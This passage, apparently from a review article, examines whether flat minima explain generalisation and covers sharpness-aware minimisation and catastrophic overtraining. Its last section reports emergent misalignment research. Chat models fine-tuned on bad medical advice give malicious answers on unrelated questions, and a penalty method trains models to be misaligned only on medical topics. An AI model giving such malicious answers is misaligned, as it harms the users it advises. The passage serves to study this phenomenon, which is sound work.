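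The CIFAR-10 experiments help to explain why Jiang and colleagues saw a stronger link. Those researchers left out data augmentation because augmented networks often couldn't reach their target loss. The newer study also finds that flatter ResNets do better when they all use the same augmentation. But augmentation improves test accuracy considerably without a matching change in sharpness, so the pattern disappears when the groups are pooled. The newer comparison didn't include depth, where the earlier measures did best.

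The way flatness is measured may also hide some of its correlation with generalisation. When da Silva and colleagues corrected for the symmetries of attention, the correlation became stronger, but its sign still differed between image and language models. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence on flat minima as mixed.

### How one setting can produce the correlation

Sharpness correlated with the learning rate in these experiments, even where the learning rate did not help predict test error. This is expected from the edge of stability, because a higher learning rate prevents training from settling in sharper regions.

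Suppose we train three networks from scratch with learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and their top Hessian eigenvalues end near 200, 67 and 20. Suppose also that larger steps help the networks learn more useful features, for reasons unrelated to curvature, and that the test errors are 8%, 7% and 6%. Ranking the networks by sharpness would then also rank them by test error, even though sharpness has no effect on test error.

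If we now fine-tune a pre-trained model at the same three rates and test it on altered images, the errors might be 30%, 33% and 40%, because larger steps overwrite more of what the model learned from its much bigger original dataset. Raising the learning rate still makes the model flatter, but it now increases test error instead of reducing it, so the flattest model is the worst. *A Modern Look* explains the CLIP results along these lines.

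Varying many settings doesn't fully solve the problem, because batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD, much as the learning rate does. Varying all of them may show the effect of one underlying cause several times.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They held up to two settings fixed and computed how much information a measure still gave about which of two networks had the larger generalisation gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Worst-case sharpness scored 0.054 and random-noise sharpness 0.024. The true gap with noise of 5 percentage points added scored 0.050, so 0.054 is a respectable score. But other settings could still have affected both sharpness and the gap. The BERT comparison comes closer to a clean test because only the seed differed, and it found no correlation.

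There may also be no single kind of flatness that suits all data. *A Modern Look* illustrates this with a linear model whose coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, with the u's and v's as its weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Compare two solutions that fit the training data equally well:

- β = (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1.
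- β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5.

The first model is flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The first is likely to generalise better if only a few inputs matter, and the second if they all matter equally, so the right measure depends on the data. Even the right measure's correlation with test loss was about 0.8 across 200 such models.

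### What sharpness-aware minimisation shows

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which appeared briefly in the first section, goes beyond correlation because it tries to change sharpness directly. Its goal is to find the θ with the lowest value of

max L(θ + e), over all moves e of length at most ρ.

Each update in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first takes a step of length ρ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

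SAM often improves the test accuracy of image classifiers, and vision transformers seem to benefit particularly. Researchers can switch it on without changing the learning rate, so a different learning rate can't explain its gains. These gains are therefore better evidence that flatness helps generalisation than any of the correlations above.

They still don't isolate flatness as the cause, because SAM changes more than curvature. For the loss 5x² + 0.5y² at the point (1, 1), a step of length ρ = 0.05 up the gradient raises the loss by about 0.51, of which 0.50 comes from the slope and 0.012 from the curvature. Away from a minimum, SAM therefore mostly penalises large gradients. With small batches, it penalises the gradient on a few examples at a time, which stays large even when the gradient over the whole dataset is close to zero.

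The size of those batches matters. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites theory that SAM with one example at a time lowers the trace of the Hessian, while SAM on the full dataset lowers the top eigenvalue. *A Modern Look* summarises earlier work which found that measuring sharpness on small subsets is important to SAM's success. A slice computed over the whole training set may therefore miss the property that helps.

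If flatness itself caused the improvement, networks that became equally flat by other means should improve just as much. The CIFAR-10 experiments, which included networks trained with and without SAM, are evidence against this. Vision transformers whose sharpness differed tenfold often had the same test error.

### Equal pre-training loss, different results

In language models, "generalisation" can mean low loss on held-out text or good performance on a new task after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied the second kind in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from known probability models so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained BERT-style transformers and a recurrent network to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to that minimum.

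Models with almost the same pre-training loss still differed in accuracy on later classification tasks. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models trained with an added objective designed to reduce accuracy on later tasks did worse, though their pre-training loss was no higher. In all three comparisons, the models with a lower Hessian trace did better.

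The design rules out differences in confidence, a possible explanation in most studies of sharpness, because every model close to the lowest possible loss gives nearly the true probabilities. Differences in weight size remain a possible explanation, since the trace changes when the weights are rescaled. Longer training could also be a shared cause, producing both flatter minima and better features. Liu and colleagues prove a direct connection only for a simplified artificial language of matched brackets.

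Their results also come from a regime that training on real text doesn't usually reach. Shivagunde and colleagues did not keep slice sharpness among their measures for predicting the task scores of models trained on real text.

### Longer pre-training can make models fragile

On web text, the association between longer training and flatter minima reverses. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Although the original model improved steadily with more pre-training, after fine-tuning the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. Its performance matched that of a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion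 tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

To find the cause, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added Gaussian noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more with every increase in training tokens. A given rise in cross-entropy raises perplexity less when a model starts from a lower value. The models trained on more tokens started lower and still rose by more, so their cross-entropy must also have risen by more. Random slices through these models therefore became steeper as the models improved.

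The flattest models in the series were the least trained, which is a counterexample to the idea that flatter networks have lower held-out loss.

Springer and colleagues explain the trade-off with a two-layer linear network that learns a d-by-d matrix one component at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s lowers the loss by s². It also gives the noise one more thing to disturb, and with noise of γ per weight this adds about 2dγ²s. The noisy network's loss therefore changes by

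(2dγ² − s)s.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. A component of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.5, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Further training always lowers the original network's loss, even past the point where it only raises the noisy network's loss.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern as adding noise. Choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint removed the damage for some tasks but not others. Under the same conditions, the team did not see the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

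Later work partly supports them. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) made small changes to language models early in fine-tuning and measured the barrier between the changed and unchanged runs. More pre-training had made runs more stable in small vision models, but in the language models it did not do so consistently and sometimes made them less stable.

### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

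In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute catastrophic overtraining to the learning rate. Most pre-training runs lower it towards the end, which allows the model to settle in sharper regions of the loss landscape. They measured sharpness in published checkpoints of five language models as the average KL divergence between each checkpoint's predictions and those of its noisy copies.

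Two of the five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sharpness stayed level during that time and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is technically not enough to claim causality.

Learning-rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of training tokens. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of decay and longer training are hard to separate completely.

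The strongest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately change sharpness. Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either AdamW (Adam with weight decay) or SAM. They measured forgetting as the rise in pre-training loss after fine-tuning. In the quadratic approximation, a small change Δ to the weights raises the loss by about ½|Δ|² times the curvature along Δ.

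In 60-million-parameter models pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, at the same fine-tuning loss. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the AdamW models, and some were slightly worse. Their loss also rose less when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights or stored them in 4 bits.

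Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pre-training loss and found that the SAM models still forgot less, which suggests that SAM does not help merely by training more slowly and so avoiding overtraining. Two quite different changes, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay period at the end of training, also reduced forgetting. Because all three methods produce flatter models and reduce forgetting, flatness is a more convincing cause here than it is for test accuracy.

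They then continued training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model for 50 billion tokens, once with SAM and once with the usual optimiser.

| Later change | Reduction in lost benchmark performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (maths) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (maths) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
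| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 40% |

Before these changes the SAM model was marginally worse, with an average score of 42.9 against 43.2.

Flatness should matter more here than for test accuracy, because fine-tuning and rounding move the weights, while testing on new data does not. The loss at the displaced weights is therefore what matters, but the relevant slice is the one along Δ. Watts and colleagues computed the curvature in that direction and found that it was lower in the SAM models. A random slice would have led to the same conclusion in their experiments, but it may not in general. The quadratic formula was also only a rough guide, usually predicting more forgetting than occurred.

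How much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on how it is fine-tuned as well as on the sharpness of the starting model. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), shifting gradually from the pre-training loss to the fine-tuning loss reduces the damage from overtraining without changing the starting model. Mixing some pre-training text into the fine-tuning data also reduces it.

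### Why narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

Researchers have also used flatness to explain emergent misalignment, in which a chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. The model could have learned to misbehave only on medical questions, so its broader misbehaviour needs an explanation.

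Anna Soligo and Ed Turner compared narrow and general misalignment in a forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To train a model that was misaligned only on medical questions, they added a penalty for any change in its predictions outside medicine. That model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

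They made such pairs in three ways: with a single vector added to the signals in one layer, and with two sizes of low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to a weight matrix. Then they disturbed each trained vector or matrix x by replacing it with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is random and perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this turns x without changing its length. For small ε it is almost the same as moving a distance of ε|x| along a random slice. The loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution in all three set-ups, and they conclude that the general solution is more stable.

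A weakness of the test is that it doesn't move every solution the same distance. The narrow solutions usually needed a longer x to work best, and the same ε moves a longer x farther. If the narrow x were 1.5 times as long and the surface equally curved around both, the same ε would raise the loss 2.25 times as much for the narrow one. Because x is added to frozen weights, its length isn't an arbitrary scale that one can safely divide out. Repeating the test with equal absolute distances would show how much of the difference is due to curvature.

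Stability may not be needed to explain the outcome. The general solution also had a lower loss on the medical training data, with a smaller x. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted back to the general solution. An optimiser that follows the loss downhill would do this even if both solutions were equally flat.

It is less clear why the broad solution should fit narrow data better. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that a narrow model must first identify whether a question is medical, and that its rare mistakes add heavily to the cross-entropy loss. For example, a narrow model that gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions, but 0.001 on the other 5%, has an average loss of 0.45. A model that always gives it a probability of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.36. A commenter objected that language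 models can easily recognise medical questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better-behaved solutions by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None produced a model with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, which fits the account based on loss.

Other results make the phenomenon look less uniform. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that a difference in response length explained much of an apparently instant recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.
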